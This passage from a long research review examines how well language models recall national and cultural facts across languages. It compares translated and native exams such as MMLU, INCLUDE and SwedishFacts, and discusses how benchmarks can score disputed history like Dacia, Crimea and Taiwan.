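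English text made up for some of the missing Persian. When a subject appeared more than 100,000 times in the English text but never in the Persian text, the model correctly answered in Persian about half of the facts it got right in English. When the subject appeared fewer than 1,000 times in English, the share was close to that of a model with no Persian training. The link with English frequency is again a correlation, because the researchers changed only the Persian text.

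The low transfer of Persian-related facts is also less surprising given how rarely their subjects appeared in English, a median of 284 times compared with 196,000 for the general facts. The model answered only 21% of them correctly in English, about what guessing would give, so it had almost no knowledge to transfer. The reported transfer rate of 25% is 6 out of 24, and many of the 24 correct English answers were probably lucky guesses.

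*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* measures how much a fact in one language is worth in another. Its researchers inserted invented facts into the training text up to 1,000 times in each language and fitted the equation

accuracy in language A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B).

The ratio β_B/β_A measures how much training on a fact once in language B helps, relative to training on it once in language A. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 360 million parameters, so training on a fact a hundred times in Arabic helped about as much as training on it once in English. The ratio was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 7 billion parameters.

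To find the reason, the researchers trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the numbers standing for each token. The copies shared words, grammar and culture, yet the ratio was indistinguishable from zero, so separate tokens were enough to prevent facts from transferring between them. Rewriting Arabic word by word with English tokens of the same meaning raised the ratio from 0.9% to 12.6%, but writing Arabic in Latin letters without translating the words did not raise it.

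The experiment with two copies of English counts against the strong form of the shared-context hypothesis, because both copies share the same culture. Words with the same form and meaning seem to matter instead. Latvian and Lithuanian have many similar words, which would fit the small Latvian surplus, but the experiments did not include two natural languages with the same alphabet.

These models are also far smaller than the ones people use. GPT-4o scored 79% on Lithuanian national history in Arabic, and Arabic text seems unlikely to cover the subject that well. Even allowing for lucky guesses, the model must carry many of these facts over from other languages. The experiments establish a cause in small models, but not how much of the problem remains in large ones.

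### Where the model comes from

Developers in different countries choose different training text, which may affect what a model can recall in each language. *The Masked Advantage* compares models from one region with all other models on that region's language or languages. It reports the gaps in log-odds, where positive numbers indicate an advantage for the local language.

| Origin of the models | Language | Number of models | Their knowledge-access gap | Other models' gap | Difference |
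|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Chinese | 6 | 1.44 | 0.74 | +0.70 |
| United Arab Emirates | Arabic | 2 | 1.25 | 0.65 | +0.60 |
| France | French | 3 | 1.05 | 0.75 | +0.30 |
| Europe-wide project | French, Polish, Dutch, Greek | 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.01 |

A difference of 0.70 is large enough that it would raise a score of 70% to 82%. Better Chinese does not seem to explain it, because the language-proficiency gap is nearly the same for the Chinese-built models (−0.37) as for the rest (−0.46). The Chinese-built models differ from the rest in how they do on questions about China.

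*The Masked Advantage* suggests that targeted regional training deepens access to local knowledge. That is plausible, but nobody varied a model's origin while keeping everything else the same. The questions about China also come from CMMLU, a public set of Chinese exam questions. Chinese-built models may have memorised more of them in the original Chinese, which would widen the gap even if their knowledge of China were no deeper.

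The Europe-wide models' origin gave them no advantage in knowledge access. Two models are weak evidence, but the result agrees with the Lithuanian scores. European text alone does not seem to be enough to improve a model's knowledge access.

### Adapting a model to a language

Developers can also take a finished model and train it further on one language. *The Masked Advantage* compares each of five such models with the average of the general models in the same language. All five had a smaller language-proficiency gap, by 0.25 to 0.52.

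The effect on knowledge access was mixed. The gap was larger than average for the two Greek models (by 0.32 and 0.44) and the Polish model (by 0.40), but smaller than average for the Persian and Arabic models (by 0.16 each). The extra training may have added knowledge about Greece and Poland to the Greek and Polish models, but mainly improved the language ability of the other two. With only five models, the split could also reflect each developer's choice of starting model.

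Comparing each adapted model with the model it was built from would be much more informative, because it would remove the difference in starting points. The Lithuanian study allows this comparison for the Nordic version of Llama 3 8b, which did no better on Lithuanian history than the ordinary version. No one has yet tested the shared-context hypothesis by giving the same Lithuanian exam to a model before and after extra training on Polish or Latvian.

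### The size of the model

Larger models know more, but when Romanou and colleagues tested open models on region-agnostic questions, they found no reliable evidence that larger models also close the gap between English and other languages. For a model of average size, the gap was 0.37 in log-odds. Each unit increase in the logarithm of the parameter count reduced the gap by an estimated 0.08, with a 95% interval from an increase of 0.21 to a reduction of 0.45.

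That interval is too wide to rule out an effect of size. If the logarithm is natural, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters is an increase of about 2.2 units, over which the gap could more than double or disappear. The fit also included models with under a billion parameters, which may be guessing in both languages. That would hide any narrowing of the gap among larger models.

In the average scores, the gap mostly narrows as models get larger. Between the smallest and largest versions in the main results, it fell from 9.2 to 4.0 points for Gemma 3, from 9.6 to 7.3 for Qwen 3 and from 16.3 to 10.1 for Llama 3.1. It also fell for Aya Expanse and stayed at 9.2 for Apertus. *The Masked Advantage* likewise finds that larger models do relatively better in the local language on culture-specific questions in most of the four model families it examines. The knowledge-access gap rises less steadily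 with size, and in some families it peaks at a medium size.

In the Lithuanian study, the gap between English and Lithuanian on general history falls from 34 points for Qwen2.5 7b to 3 for the 72b version. Lithuanian has far more text than many of the 91 languages in *INCLUDE-2.0*, so increasing model size may help more in Lithuanian than in Ga or Dangme.

Model size also affected the national-history scores far more than any grouping of languages did. Llama 3.1 70b scored 19 to 29 points higher than the 8b version on Lithuanian history in all nine languages.

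## Can a translated general-knowledge test stand in for a national exam?

Scores on national history depend heavily on the model, so anyone who wants good answers about Lithuania has to compare models. Developers rarely use Lithuanian exams for this. They usually translate an English test, often MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A translated MMLU tends to rank models in nearly the same order as a native test does, but it can't measure how well any of them answers questions about Lithuania.

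Barth and Rehm point out that translation is quick and cheap. It also puts the same questions into every language, so if the translations are sound, a score in Estonian can be compared with one in Danish, whereas two national exams have no common scale. The developers of EuroLLM and Teuken-7B, two models built for the languages of the European Union, relied on machine-translated English tests for this reason.

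Translated versions of MMLU are still used to rank new models. Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* compares models on a short version in 16 languages, including Swahili, and the highest score it lists is 93.2%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The Swahili questions are the same as the English ones, which include no Tanzanian history, so a high score in Swahili doesn't show that a model knows East Africa well.

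### Whose knowledge MMLU contains

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) checked how much of the test depends on a particular culture or place. They drew 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and had 200 annotators read the English originals. For each question, at least three annotators marked whether a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. A question counted as culture-specific if at least half of its annotators marked the same kind of knowledge as required.

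By this rule, 792 questions (28%) were culture-specific. The share was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and mathematics. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture tags, and most of those questions concerned the United States. North America accounted for 64.5% of the region tags and Europe for 20.4%.

The published percentages imply that only about 110 of the 2,850 questions require knowledge of Europe. Almost a third of these are about Britain or France, and the breakdown by country does not list Lithuania or Poland. One of the history questions is "What was the key difference between US expansion pre- and post-1865?" A Lithuanian translation of this question tests whether a model can discuss American history in Lithuanian.

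Singh and colleagues then produced versions of the whole test in 41 other languages. Native speakers or professional translators worked on many of these, but the Lithuanian and Polish versions are entirely machine-translated.

### How far the rankings move

To see whether culture-specific questions favour different models, Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on all the audited questions, then separately on the culture-agnostic and culture-specific ones. Compared with the full ranking, an average of 3.4 models per language changed rank on the culture-agnostic questions, by 3.7 places in total, while 5.7 changed rank on the culture-specific questions, by 7.3 places in total.

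The paper's introduction describes the second figure as an average shift of 7.3 positions, but its appendix tables show that 7.3 is the sum over all 14 models, or about half a place per model. In Lithuanian, no model changed rank on the culture-agnostic questions, and only two did on the culture-specific ones, by two places each. Rankings changed most in Chinese, where 12 of the 14 models moved.

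Some of the difference between the two kinds of question would arise even if culture played no part. The culture-agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them can hardly differ much from the full ranking. Science and mathematics make up 45% of the culture-agnostic questions but only 3% of the culture-specific ones, so a model that is relatively good at the humanities will rank higher on the culture-specific ones whatever it knows about America.

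The mix of subjects also affects the scores. On average, models did better on the culture-specific questions than on the rest, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the large share of humanities and social science questions. On the short version of the test, which has equal numbers of both kinds and a more even mix of subjects, models did worse on the culture-specific questions.

### Seven native tests and their translated rivals

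All of these comparisons use only MMLU. In *Gold vs. Translation* (October 2026), Thellmann and colleagues ran 29 models on both native and translated tests to find out whether a translated test can replace a native one. They paired seven sets of native questions in five Nordic and Baltic languages with about 2,800 MMLU questions per language, translated with DeepL.

None of the seven sets is purely a history test. The Lithuanian and Estonian sets from *INCLUDE* contain local exam questions. Skolprov combines the Swedish university entrance exam with licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists. The Estonian school exams cover eight subjects, and 261 of their 1,614 questions are on history. The other sets are Denmark's citizenship and residence tests, quizzes from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, and SwedishFacts, which asks about Swedish people and events.

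Thellmann and colleagues measured how well the two rankings agree with Kendall's rank correlation, usually written τ (tau). It considers every possible pair of models and checks whether the same one is ahead on both tests:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

τ is 1 if the two tests rank the models identically, −1 if one ranking reverses the other, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Thellmann and colleagues used a version that also corrects for ties. With 29 models there are 406 pairs, so a τ of 0.89 means that about 384 pairs are in the same order on both tests and 22 are not. At 0.51, the split is roughly 307 to 99.

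| Native test | Language | Questions | Culture-specific | Rank agreement, τ (95% interval) | Models in both top fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | Swedish | 545 | 14% | 0.89 (0.78 to 0.96) | 5 |
| School exams | Estonian | 1,614 | 45% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.96) | 5 |
| *INCLUDE* | Lithuanian | 534 | 69% | 0.87 (0.79 to 0.93) | 5 |
| NRK quizzes | Norwegian | 3,600 | 86% | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.92) | 4 |
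| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 668 | 95% | 0.82 (0.73 to 0.90) | 3 |
| *INCLUDE* | Estonian | 224 | 17% | 0.72 (0.58 to 0.83) | 3 |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish | 1,292 | 98% | 0.51 (0.25 to 0.74) | 3 |

The shares of culture-specific questions are based on GPT-5.2's labels and are probably slightly too high. Agreement mostly falls as the share rises, but the Estonian *INCLUDE* set has few culture-specific questions and the second-lowest agreement. Thellmann and colleagues suggest that this may be because the set has only 224 questions, which gives chance more influence on the ranking.

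The wide range of model sizes, from 360 million to 123 billion parameters, also makes high agreement easier to reach. A very large model will beat a tiny one on almost any test, so many of the 406 model pairs provide little evidence of whether the two tests measure the same thing.

### What the translated score adds

Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether the translated score helps to predict the native score once a model's size and its reading skill in the language are known. They measured reading skill with the Belebele test. For each native test they fitted two equations:

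native score = a + b × log(parameters) + c × Belebele score,

native score = a + b × log(parameters) + c × Belebele score + d × translated MMLU score.

The measure of success is R², the share of the variation in native scores that an equation accounts for. Adding a term to an equation can't lower its R², so a small rise doesn't by itself prove that the term is useful.

Thellmann and colleagues called a result robust if the improvement was statistically significant, the coefficient d stayed clear of zero when they redrew the sample of models 5,000 times, and d remained positive and significant whichever of the 17 model families they left out. A marginal result was significant overall but failed one of the other two conditions, and a null result showed no reliable improvement.

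| Native test | R² without translated score | R² with it | Share of remaining variation explained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 0.856 | 0.984 | 89% | Robust |
| *INCLUDE*, Lithuanian | 0.890 | 0.965 | 69% | Robust |
| NRK quizzes | 0.934 | 0.975 | 62% | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.954 | 0.979 | 53% | Robust |
| *INCLUDE*, Estonian | 0.818 | 0.877 | 32% | Marginal |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.951 | 0.960 | 18% | Marginal |
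| SwedishFacts | 0.353 | 0.388 | 5% | Null |

The fourth column, calculated from the published correlations, makes the tests easier to compare. For the Estonian school exams, the translated score raises R² by only 0.024, but that is about half of the variance that model size and reading skill leave unexplained.

The Lithuanian result is the most surprising of the robust ones. Native speakers judged 66 of a sample of 100 questions from this set to be culture-specific. Yet the translated American test predicted how the models ranked on the culture-specific questions (τ of 0.85) about as well as on the rest (0.82). Not all of these questions are about Lithuania, but the models that do well on American questions in Lithuanian are largely the ones that do well on the Lithuanian exams.

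A model's general strength could explain this, because parameter count measures it only crudely. Thellmann and colleagues checked by adding each model's score on the English MMLU questions to both equations. The translated score still improved the prediction significantly for six of the seven tests. For the Lithuanian set, adding the English score to size and reading skill left R² practically unchanged at 0.890. Adding the Lithuanian version then raised it to 0.977.

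The translated test plausibly measures how well a model can use its knowledge in Lithuanian, which matters in any Lithuanian exam but is different from knowing Lithuanian history. However, Thellmann and colleagues warn that the English, translated and Belebele scores overlap too much to isolate a purely language-specific effect.

### The Swedish exception

*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (Kunz, 2025) introduces SwedishFacts, where the translated score was least useful. Two student assistants wrote the questions. Most are about the guests who hosted a popular summer radio programme between 2018 and 2024, and the rest are about sports events. Some answers are well known abroad, but others are obscure even in Sweden, such as the brand of bicycle that one man rides in a long-distance race.

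The best of the nine open models Kunz tested answered about a quarter of the questions correctly. In Swedish, Gemma 3 27B scored 25.0%, while EuroLLM 9B and AI Sweden's Nordic version of Llama 3 8b, both about a third of its size, scored 23.1%. Kunz attributes the smaller models' similar scores to their better coverage of Swedish. The ordinary Llama 3 8b scored 19.9%. The Nordic version correctly answered 134 questions that the original missed, and missed 92 that the original got right, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The extra Nordic text evidently helped this model with questions about Sweden, though it did not help with Lithuanian history.

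If local text matters this much, a test of American and general knowledge should be a poor predictor of how well a model answers questions about Sweden. But SwedishFacts is also the only one of the seven tests without answer options, and Thellmann and colleagues stress that this format, rather than the Swedish content, may explain any mismatch with the other tests.

There is some evidence for each explanation. The Danish tests are multiple-choice and almost entirely culture-specific, and the translated score added little there too, which suggests that local content is the reason. But the Norwegian quizzes are also highly culture-specific and gave a robust result. Kunz's results show how much the format can matter. Gemma 3 27B scored 0% when its replies had to match the expected Swedish answers exactly, and 25% when they only had to contain the right words. Under either rule, a model's rank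 may depend partly on how it phrases its answers.

### The same order at a lower level

Even if two tests ranked the models in exactly the same order, the rankings would not show how much the models know. In this invented example, four models take a translated test and two national-history exams, all with four options per question.

| Model | Translated test | History of country A | History of country B |
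|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 85% | 55% |
| Second | 80% | 76% | 48% |
| Third | 70% | 67% | 41% |
| Fourth | 60% | 58% | 34% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, so τ is 1 for both countries. R² is also 1 for both, because country A's scores are exactly 0.9 times the translated score plus 4 points, and country B's are 0.7 times the translated score minus 8. Neither statistic shows that the best model, after allowing for blind guessing, knows about 80% of the answers for country A and only 40% for country B. Someone who saw only its 90% score on the translated test could not tell which country's pupils it would serve badly.

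Rank correlation doesn't measure the level of the scores, and in the regression any constant shortfall becomes part of the constant term a. Estimating a requires native scores for many models, so researchers would still have to run the national exam. The paper by Thellmann and colleagues gives rankings and regressions but not the models' scores. But they have released the results for each model and question, so other researchers could compare the level of the scores on each native test with that on its translated counterpart.

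*INCLUDE-2.0* reports a similar pattern in real models. The four commercial models that Romanou and colleagues tested rank in the same order on region-agnostic and region-embedded questions, with Gemini 3.5 Flash first, followed by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini. But each scores 6 to 10 points lower on the region-embedded questions.

A translated test is also less reliable for choosing between the leading models than for sorting good models from bad. The Lithuanian set and the translated test had the same five best models, but only one model was in the top three on both. The same was true of Skolprov, which had the highest rank agreement.

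A developer who has only a translated test could add a small native one to estimate how well a model would score on the national exam. With 200 exam questions, a score near 55% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. That is too wide to rank the leading models, but narrow enough to distinguish scores for country A from those for country B.

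## What does a score mean when countries disagree about the history?

Romanian and Hungarian historians have long disagreed about what happened in the Roman province of Dacia after the emperor Aurelian withdrew from it in the 270s. Romanian textbooks teach that a Latin-speaking population stayed and became the Romanians. Many Hungarian historians hold that the Romanians' ancestors arrived from south of the Danube centuries later. If a Romanian exam asks who lived in Transylvania when the Hungarians came and a model gives the Hungarian account, the model loses the mark, just as it would if it had learned nothing about Dacia.

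An answer key records what one state's curriculum accepts. For most questions, every curriculum accepts the same answer. Where curricula differ, a wrong answer can mean either that the model hasn't learned the history or that it has learned another country's account. A model that guesses will spread its errors over all the wrong options, while one that has learned the rival account will keep choosing the options that match it. On a Romanian test, a researcher can also repeat the question and add "according to Romanian school textbooks". If the model now gives the answer in the key, it had probably already learned the Romanian account.

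Some answer keys deliberately accept only one side's position. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, passed an answer only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoided phrases such as "province of China". A model that answered "What is the capital of Taiwan?" with only "Taipei" would fail. GPT-5.2 passed all ten questions in both languages, and the Chinese model Qwen3 Max passed none. Qwen3 Max's score reflects its political stance and is very little evidence of what it knows about Taiwan.

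### Facts, names and judgements

Many questions about a bitter dispute still have a settled answer. In 1920, Hungary signed the Treaty of Trianon, which confirmed that Transylvania now belonged to Romania. A model that gives another year is wrong by both countries' accounts, so accuracy on such questions is a fair measure of what it knows.

In other cases, countries agree on much of what happened but name it differently or select different parts of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of state media articles, has examples from Crimea, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014. Russian state media write of "reunification" and give the peninsula's leader, Sergei Aksyonov, his official title, while Ukrainian state media call him the head of a "puppet government". Russian articles on the water supply document Crimea's shortage after a canal was closed, while Ukrainian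 ones focus on infrastructure on the mainland. Both sets of facts could be accurate, but an exam based on one would favour a model trained on that country's press.

A question that is otherwise factual can also contain a national name. "In what year was Crimea reunited with Russia?" asks for a date that both sides accept, yet a response that rejects the wording and gives no year would lose the mark. Neutral wording solves this problem when a neutral name exists, but not when the question asks for the name itself. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models whether "the Persian Gulf" is the correct name for the water between Iran and the Arabian Peninsula. Eight answered yes, although Arab governments call it the Arabian Gulf.

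Countries also dispute judgements, such as whether the Treaty of Trianon was an injustice to the Hungarians. Evidence about borders and populations bears on the question, but the answer also depends on what one considers just. The dispute over the fate of the Latin speakers in Dacia is different because it has a true answer, though the surviving evidence may be too thin to establish it. Marking one multiple-choice answer as correct in either case implies more certainty than historians have.

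### Fourteen statements about Romania

Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, tested how models handle disputed history. They chose 14 debated statements covering the Middle Ages to the fall of communism, and refined the wording with a professional medievalist. They put the statements to 13 models in Romanian, English, Hungarian and Russian. They included Hungarian because Hungary has a rival account of many of the events, and Russian because Russia has long been a major power in the region.

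The models responded to each statement in three ways. First they had to answer with one word, "Yes" or "No"; the instructions ruled out "It depends". Then they rated their agreement from 1 to 10. Finally they wrote a structured essay of up to 500 words on the statement's accuracy, which another model scored. Cocu and colleagues ran the test four times at the default temperature and once at a lower one. Temperature controls how much a model's replies vary at random.

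| Language | Same yes-or-no answer in all four runs | Average spread of the ratings (standard deviation) | Same yes-or-no answer at the lower temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Hungarian | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Romanian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

A model that chose between two answers at random would give the same answer all four times on only one statement in eight. If it gave its usual answer 93% of the time, that would happen on about 75% of statements, since 0.93⁴ is about 0.75. The models were therefore far from random, but on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the statements a second run could have produced a different result. The differences between languages are small. Each figure is based on 182 model-statement pairs, so the gap between English and Russian is about 11 pairs and could be due to chance.

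Cocu and colleagues also compared the answers in each language with the consensus of all models and languages. Answers in every language matched the consensus almost perfectly on two statements, one about Ottoman rule over the Romanian lands and the other about the Antonescu regime's responsibility for Holocaust crimes in Romania. The Hungarian answers differed from the consensus on whether Transylvania's population was predominantly Romanian in 1918, with an agreement of 0.38. The Russian answers differed most on whether the early contributions of Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's last communist ruler, to people's welfare were "irrefutable" (0.15), and also differed on continuity in Dacia (0.31).

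Cocu and colleagues conclude that models reproduce the dominant account in each language's training text. The Hungarian result fits this, since the answers lean the same way as Hungarian accounts, but the evidence is weak. The three low figures equal 5, 2 and 4 out of 13, so each is probably a share of the 13 models, and two more models would have put Hungarian in line with the majority. Testing 14 statements in four languages also produces 56 figures, and a few will look odd by chance. Cocu and colleagues link the Russian results to the training data of Chinese models. But if only two of the 13 models sided with the consensus on Ceaușescu, most of the American and European models departed from it too.

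The wording could also produce these differences. Hungary's own 1910 census counted Romanian speakers as a little over half of Transylvania's population. A model could give that figure correctly and still reject "predominantly", or accept it in a language where the translated word is weaker. A model could also accept that Ceaușescu made some early improvements but reject the claim that they are irrefutable. Cocu and colleagues do not describe checking whether the statements are equally strong in all four languages.

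Several of the statements are hard to answer with only yes or no. One is that many bad traits of modern Romanian society come from the Phanariot period, when Greek princes governed on behalf of the Ottomans. Another is that the cruelty of Vlad Țepeș, the ruler behind the Dracula legend, was pathological. A careful historian would probably answer "it depends", which the instructions forbid. Cocu and colleagues report that models often reversed their stance between the yes-or-no question and the rating, which they see as a lack of consistent reasoning. Some of the reversals may have occurred only because a model with no firm stance had to pick a side.

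The consensus is also a poor substitute for the truth. It is a vote among 13 models trained on overlapping text, so they may share mistakes, and a well-founded answer that appears only in Hungarian would count as a departure from the consensus. The essay scores don't solve this problem. Cocu and colleagues describe the judging model as rating nuance, neutrality and accuracy, but the instruction they print is only to rate how far the essay agrees with the statement.

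### Larger tests of the same idea

The language of a question can change a model's answer about a disputed territory. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced 726 questions on 251 disputed territories in 49 languages. It gives the example of a model that said a territory belonged to Spain when asked in Spanish or English, but to Morocco when asked in Arabic. Newer studies are large enough to measure the effect.

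For *Same question, different history* (2026), Guey, Zhang and colleagues asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages and collected 75,896 usable answers. Each dispute has claimants from at least two countries. Russia, for example, credits Alexander Popov with inventing radio, while Italy credits Guglielmo Marconi. The table shows the percentage of answers that named a claimant.

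| Claimant and dispute | Language of the claimant's country | Named in that language | Named in the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov, radio | Russian | 85 | 48 |
| Bi Sheng, printing | Chinese | 98 | 79 |
| Santos-Dumont, aeroplane | Portuguese | 81 | 66 |
| Meucci, telephone | Italian | 89 | 83 |
| Wright brothers, aeroplane | English | 99 | 98 |

Across all claimants, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of naming that claimant by 80%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 143%. A claimant named in 50% of answers would then be named in 64%. Answers in the claimant's language were slightly shorter, so the models were not just listing more people. The models nearly always replied in the language of the question, so Guey and colleagues can't tell whether the language of the question or of the reply matters more.

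If a Russian exam asks who invented the radio and the answer key gives Popov, a model that has learned about both Popov and Marconi will often be marked right in Russian and wrong in English. A researcher may conclude that the model recalls Russian history better in Russian, when the language actually changed which account it gave. Some of the own-language advantage that researchers measure on national exams could come from such questions, and subtracting the language-proficiency gap would not remove it.

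Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, covers the most languages. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, ten times each, in 112 languages. The statements come in pairs. One, for example, bases Russia's claim to Crimea on historical ties, and its partner bases Ukraine's on recognised borders. The measure is

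balance = mean agreement with the pro-Russian statements − mean agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements,

on a scale from −100 to +100. The balance favoured Ukraine in every language, but by 70 points in Ukrainian and only 45 in Russian. When Chupilkin assigned the languages to countries, the most pro-Ukrainian after Ukraine were Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland. Neighbours with a related past thus resemble one another in the accounts that models give in their languages, although the Lithuanian exam scores showed no clear sign of this for knowledge.

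Across 35 countries, the balance tended to be closer to Russia's side where the public viewed Russia more favourably, with a correlation of 0.57. Part of the worldwide pattern may be due to models' weak skill in some languages. A model that handles a language poorly will probably give statements middling ratings, which pulls the balance towards zero and makes it look more pro-Russian. The balance was weakest in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with very little text online, and countries such as Mali, Laos and the Maldives also came out as relatively close to Russia. Chupilkin checked the translations only automatically and reports no control for the models' skill in each language. Weak language skill can't explain the gap between Ukrainian and Russian, though, because far more text is available for training models in Russian than in Ukrainian.

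Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave four models two national accounts of each of 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, and asked which account was correct. The models could also answer that both were correct or both wrong. They report only marginal differences between the results in English, Russian, French and Chinese.

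Their tables are less clear than that. On the 14 events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini preferred the American account in 79% of cases in English and 57% in Chinese. The Russian model GigaChat fell from 71% to 50%, but the Chinese model Qwen2.5 72B rose from 29% to 50%. The shifts don't all go in the same direction. Each amounts to only three events, so the test is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

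The design may also explain why language mattered less here. A model shown both accounts does not need to recall either, whereas a model asked about the radio must recall Popov unprompted. Naming two claimants in the question also made one-sided answers rarer in the radio study. The design can't be the full explanation, because Chupilkin's models were also shown the statements, though only one side at a time.

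The format of a question can matter as much as its language. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested five models on four East Asian disputes, including the one over the islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. When the questions were open, the Korean model Bllossom 8B gave 12 neutral or unusable answers out of 16. When it had to choose between two countries, it gave none. For Qwen1.5 7B, a Chinese model, the number fell from nine to two. These models are small and old, and forcing a choice may create a stance that a model did not already have.

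Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B in Russian how probable it was that Ukrainians are a distinct nation rather than one people with the Russians. When the prompt was long and analytical, the model wrote that the evidence for a distinct nation was much stronger, but then gave that view a probability of only 35%. When the prompt was short and conversational, it gave 75%. A percentage from one prompt is therefore not a stable measure of a model's position.

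They also compared versions of Gemma adapted for Ukrainian and Russian users. When asked about ten disputed claims in Russian with the analytical prompt, the Ukrainian version gave the internationally recognised position 50.5% on average, and the Russian version gave it 78%. Extra training on a country's language evidently does not ensure that a model gives that country's account.

### Ways of scoring a disputed question

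The easiest course is to leave disputed questions out. This gives a cleaner measure of knowledge and is probably the best choice for comparing scores between languages or countries. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) shows how easily disputed questions get in unnoticed. It took its expected answers from Wikidata, an open database that lists Loaita Cay in the South China Sea under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. However, pupils ask about disputes too, and a test that leaves them out can't detect one-sided answers. Someone also has to decide what counts as disputed. If denial by a government or a political movement were enough, the test would lose questions on well-documented atrocities.

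An evaluator can instead name the country in the prompt, as Romanou and colleagues do. The question "According to the Romanian curriculum, who lived in Transylvania when the Hungarians arrived?" has a definite answer, which a model can give without endorsing it. Models respond to such cues. When Salnikov and colleagues told their four models to answer as a Chinese patriot, the models chose China's account in 93% to 100% of the events between China and the United States, compared with 14% to 24% without that instruction.

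But few pupils will name a curriculum when they ask a chatbot for help, so the result shows a model's ability rather than its usual answers. Naming countries can also have uneven effects. Qwen2.5 72B rated the British and American accounts equally correct for one of 11 events, but for eight when Salnikov and colleagues labelled each account with its country.

Naming the country does not necessarily remove the influence of language either. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, the four commercial models gained more from the original language on region-conditional questions, whose accepted answers differ by country, than on region-agnostic ones. The extra gain, calculated from accuracies published by Romanou and colleagues, is between 1.5 and 2.5 points for three of the models and 7.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7. Poor translation may account for some of it, and most of the region-conditional questions seem to concern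 laws and licences rather than history.

Accepting several answers works well when more than one is correct. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives the example of a cinema in Tangier with three founders, only one of whom is in the key. The same approach would stop a model from losing marks for answering Marconi in a Russian exam. But it also raises the score a model can get by guessing. If two of four options count as right, blind guessing scores 50%, and a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 80% instead of 70%. It also hides the bias being tested, since a model that always gives the American or British answer would get full marks. To avoid this, an evaluator would have to report which of the accepted answers the model gave in each language.

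The remaining option is to score whether a model acknowledges the dispute. Guey and colleagues sorted answers into three levels: one claimant presented as settled fact, a main claimant with at least one rival or some mention of a dispute, and a question presented as open. Only 4.6% of the answers were at the first level. For insulin the share was 23.6%, mostly because models credited Canada's Frederick Banting and left out Romania's Nicolae Paulescu. Accuracy doesn't measure whether a model acknowledges a dispute. This method does, and it can also score essays, such as those on the Polish exam that accepted a doubtful thesis and still earned nearly full marks.

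The finer distinctions are hard to score reliably. The two language models that graded the answers agreed on the level in 79% of cases, with a kappa of 0.61, and most of their disagreements were about whether an answer belonged in the second or third level. They agreed on 97% when they only had to pick out answers with no acknowledgment at all. The kappa was still only 0.60, because such answers are so rare that the graders would agree on more than 90% by chance. No human checked the grading. The wording of the question also affects the answers. Models presented one claimant's position as settled fact in 11.2% of answers to open questions, but in only 3.1% when the question named two claimants.

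A bigger objection is that a model can treat settled history as disputed. For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual account and a revisionist one that governments or movements have promoted. One is the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, when a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals and Soviet officials hid the accident. They mark a model down for "false balance", which means treating the two accounts as equally valid. Under neutral prompts, 11% to 32% of answers failed to match the factual account, depending on the model. When the prompt asked for the revisionist version, the range rose to 81% to 97%.

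An answer that says "historians disagree about this" should therefore gain credit on Dacia and lose it on Kyshtym. Historians from more than one country need to help decide which rule applies to each question before any model is tested. Ortu and colleagues wrote their reference accounts without professional historians, and Cocu and colleagues mention consulting only one. If evaluators report this score separately from accuracy, a model's accuracy score on Romanian history will not depend on how tactfully it writes about Transylvania.
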